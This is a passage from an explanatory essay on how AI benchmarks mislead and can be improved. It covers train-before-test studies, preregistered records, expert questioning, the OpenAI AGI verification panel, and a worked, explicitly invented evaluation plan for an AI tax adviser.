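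The figure of 29 also depends on an unusual choice. The researchers calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. With 400 questions and top scores from 88% to 92%, this gives an S of 0.84, which counts as saturated. The ordinary standard error would give 0.03. The two methods ranked the benchmarks similarly, but placed only 18% of them in the same one of five saturation bands. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly by construction, because the standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows.

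### The same practice for every system

Testers can't stop developers from tuning systems for a test, but they can give every system the same training before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained each of 61 models separately on practice material for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models, and compared the rankings before and after this training.

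They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about 24% of model pairs before the practice and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

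This is strong evidence that unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Such a wide range makes agreement easier, but it can't explain the improvement because the same models were tested both times. Because of that range, though, the results don't show how well the method would separate leading products, which are much larger and closer in quality. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where the training had gone wrong, for instance because more than a fifth of the models had failed to improve.

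The result can depend heavily on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on which collection supplied its 1,000 practice examples. The paper's method uses a single example with its answer, then rewards the model for giving its own most frequent answer. Changing the example changed the score by less than 1%. On a test of clinical decisions, models that did badly at first came close to doctors' accuracy after this practice, so equal preparation can also correct scores that are too low.

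*Leaderboard Incentives* also gives a theoretical argument for the method. It models a leaderboard as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Under mild conditions, training every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

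Equal practice is most useful to a firm that plans to train a model on its own work. Zhang and colleagues say that it measures a model's potential, while ordinary testing remains useful for measuring whether a model is ready to use. A buyer who wants a finished tax adviser needs ordinary testing, and the seller might not let her train the product.

### Published records

A tester can also publish what she planned, what she ran and how she graded it. If she records her pass mark and the version under test in advance, nobody can try 20 versions and report the best one. She can keep the questions secret and instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a question later.

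*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of artificial library records, includes a small example. Its researchers tested whether it ranked embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, in the same order as two collections of real records. Before running three of the four versions of the task, they required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a lower limit above zero, against both collections in at least three versions. They published the dated rule with their code and disclosed that they already knew the results for the remaining version, 0.88 and 0.78 on a smaller group of models. Probably only two of the other three versions therefore had to pass.

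The record of a test has to include the grading rules. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that test models on rating software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models very differently, with a rank correlation (τ) of 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. They differed in how they extracted answers, treated aliases and scored responses. Without those details, a reader might have concluded that the models' abilities were unstable.

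Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing records makes developers tune less. It does make mistakes easier to find, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench showed.

### Free questioning by experts

A developer can't prepare for particular questions if an expert can ask anything. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, proposed a version of the Turing test based on this principle in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003). He thought general conversation mainly tested breadth of knowledge, and he wanted to test the quality of reasoning.

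The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a judge from the US National Academies questions a computer and a fellow member without knowing which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as with any colleague. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field can't reliably tell it from the human.

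Feigenbaum suggested repeating the game with different experts but didn't say how often, and a short test greatly favours the computer. Suppose judges can identify the computer 80% of the time in each of the three fields. In five rounds, they would have to be right every time to do significantly better than guessing at the usual 5% level, and they have a 33% chance of doing that. The computer would therefore pass in at least one field 96% of the time. With 30 rounds in each field, its chance of passing falls to about 7%.

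A computer can fail a test that asks experts to identify it even when its work is good. An expert might recognise it by its writing style, as some of GDPval's graders could. Feigenbaum noted that a computer far better than any human would also be easy to identify, because it would offer correct theories that nobody had thought of. Asking the judges which answer is better, as MYCIN's evaluators in effect did, avoids this problem.

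### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by the company that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). A lot of money depended on the panel's verdict, because Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service were to last until AGI.

The panel would have needed to know which definition of AGI it was verifying. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to a press report from December 2024, the contract instead required systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. An expert could test a sample of tasks under the charter's definition, but applying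 the profit definition would require accounting expertise.

The two companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but in April they amended the agreement. According to Microsoft's summary, OpenAI's payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive. The summary doesn't mention the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report, also links the new wording to that clause. Willison's conclusion is an inference from the published terms, but a strong one, because the panel's verdict no longer seems to affect any payment or right.

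OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then told reporters in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI. Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) describes how Australian specialists responded. There is no sign that the panel examined the claim, so nobody has learned how such a panel would work.

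### When the system knows more than its examiners

An expert can often check work that she couldn't have done. If an AI tax adviser finds a relief she had never heard of, she can look up the provision and recalculate the bill. Feigenbaum similarly expected people to recognise a superior computer's theories because they would withstand scrutiny when explained and be worth testing by experiment. But some advice, such as how a court will treat a new kind of trust, is hard to check even with an explanation, and the court may take years to decide.

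AI graders offer only limited help. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that they are biased towards their own answers. Human grades can correct for this bias, but when the system under test is at least as good as the AI grader, using the grader can at most halve the number of human grades needed, for example from 1,000 to 500.

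### Reliable rankings without reliable scores

Hardt, who also worked on the train-before-test study, has written a book on the science of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. In his essay, Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that they can rank models correctly even when the scores mean little.

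The best evidence comes from image recognition. Models' scores changed a good deal from one set of photographs to another, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data designed to differ as much as possible from ImageNet except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

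Hardt accepts that this stability is weaker for language models, partly because some have been trained more than others on tasks like those in the tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between common-sense tests and practical tasks, and that the top three models were often different.

Another problem with combining many tests into one ranking is that adding new systems can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose system A beats system B on two of three tax tests, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak systems then enter and beat A only on the third test. A now ranks first, first and fourth, an average of 2, so B takes the lead with its unchanged average of 1.67.

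Some readers may also need a different ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates a model's contribution from that of the software around it. That helps a developer choosing a model to build on, but someone buying a finished product needs to rank the model and software together.

Even a perfect ranking couldn't verify a claim of competence, because the best system may still be bad, as the first agents on the Remote Labor Index were. A ranking can help a lot if a buyer has already decided to use some AI tax adviser, but a buyer who is deciding whether to trust any of them needs a score on work like hers and a count of serious failures.

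### A test for the tax adviser

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend defining the intended inference, listing the conditions it needs, gathering evidence for and against them, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. Suppose an accounting firm follows this advice before using the tax adviser for its smaller clients. It writes down the claim it wants to test: the system answers at least 90% of these clients' enquiries acceptably, prepares at least 75% of their returns acceptably, and gives seriously bad advice in at most 2% of answers. The firm defines seriously bad advice as advice that could cost a client more than $5,000 or lead to prosecution. The 2% limit assumes that an accountant will read every answer before it goes out.

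The firm defines the domain from last year's enquiries. The mix matters because, as *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found by drawing sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways, scores and rankings both change with how the set is made up. The firm divides the enquiries into four fields and sets 150 questions in each. These results are invented:

| Field | Share of enquiries | Acceptable answers out of 150 |
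|---|---|---|
| Employment and pensions | 50% | 144 (96%) |
| Sole traders | 30% | 141 (94%) |
| Property and inheritance | 15% | 138 (92%) |
| Foreign income and emigration | 5% | 120 (80%) |

The average, weighted by the shares, is 94%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. A random sample of 600 enquiries would have included only about 30 on foreign income and emigration, giving that field a margin of about 14 points instead of 6.

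Most of the questions are enquiries that the firm receives after the developer has fixed the version under test. The firm's accountants answer the clients as usual, and the system's answers go only to the graders. Nobody could have predicted these questions, and they come in the clients' own words, so the system has little sign that it is being tested. The firm would have to collect 3,000 enquiries to get 150 about foreign income, so outside accountants write the missing ones by changing the facts of older cases.

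The firm also gives the system 60 whole cases, drawn at random, because good answers to separate enquiries don't show that it can prepare a return. Each case begins with a client's folder of papers. The system has to ask a staff member who knows the client for anything that is missing, and the staff member answers only what it asks. The firm's own accountants prepare the same 60 returns.

Two tax specialists from outside the firm grade each piece of work separately, and a third settles disagreements. All the returns are in the same format and in random order, so the graders don't know which ones the system prepared. The firm also slips in 30 answers that contain known serious errors. If the graders catch 27 of them, they probably miss about a tenth of such errors, and the firm has to raise its estimate of the failure rate accordingly. If grading costs $10 for an enquiry and $200 for a return,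 the two main graders cost about $60,000.

Before starting, the firm publishes the plan, the pass marks and the version number. Afterwards it publishes every grade, including any from abandoned runs. It doesn't give the system extra practice, because it wants to test the product it would buy.

Suppose the system prepares 54 of the 60 returns acceptably and the graders find no serious failure in its 600 answers. Its true success rate on returns is probably between 80% and 95%. Serious failures could still make up about 1% of answers to enquiries, or 1.1% after allowing for what the graders miss. The 1% figure would be 0.5% if the 600 questions had been drawn at random from the firm's enquiries, but half of those enquiries are about employment and pensions, and only 150 questions tested that field.

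The system passes, so the firm can use this version for its current mix of clients under this year's tax law. An accountant still has to read every answer, because a failure rate of 1.1% would mean about one serious failure in every 90 answers. A firm that mostly advises emigrants should rely on the 80% figure, and any firm that installs the developer's next version needs to test it with new questions.
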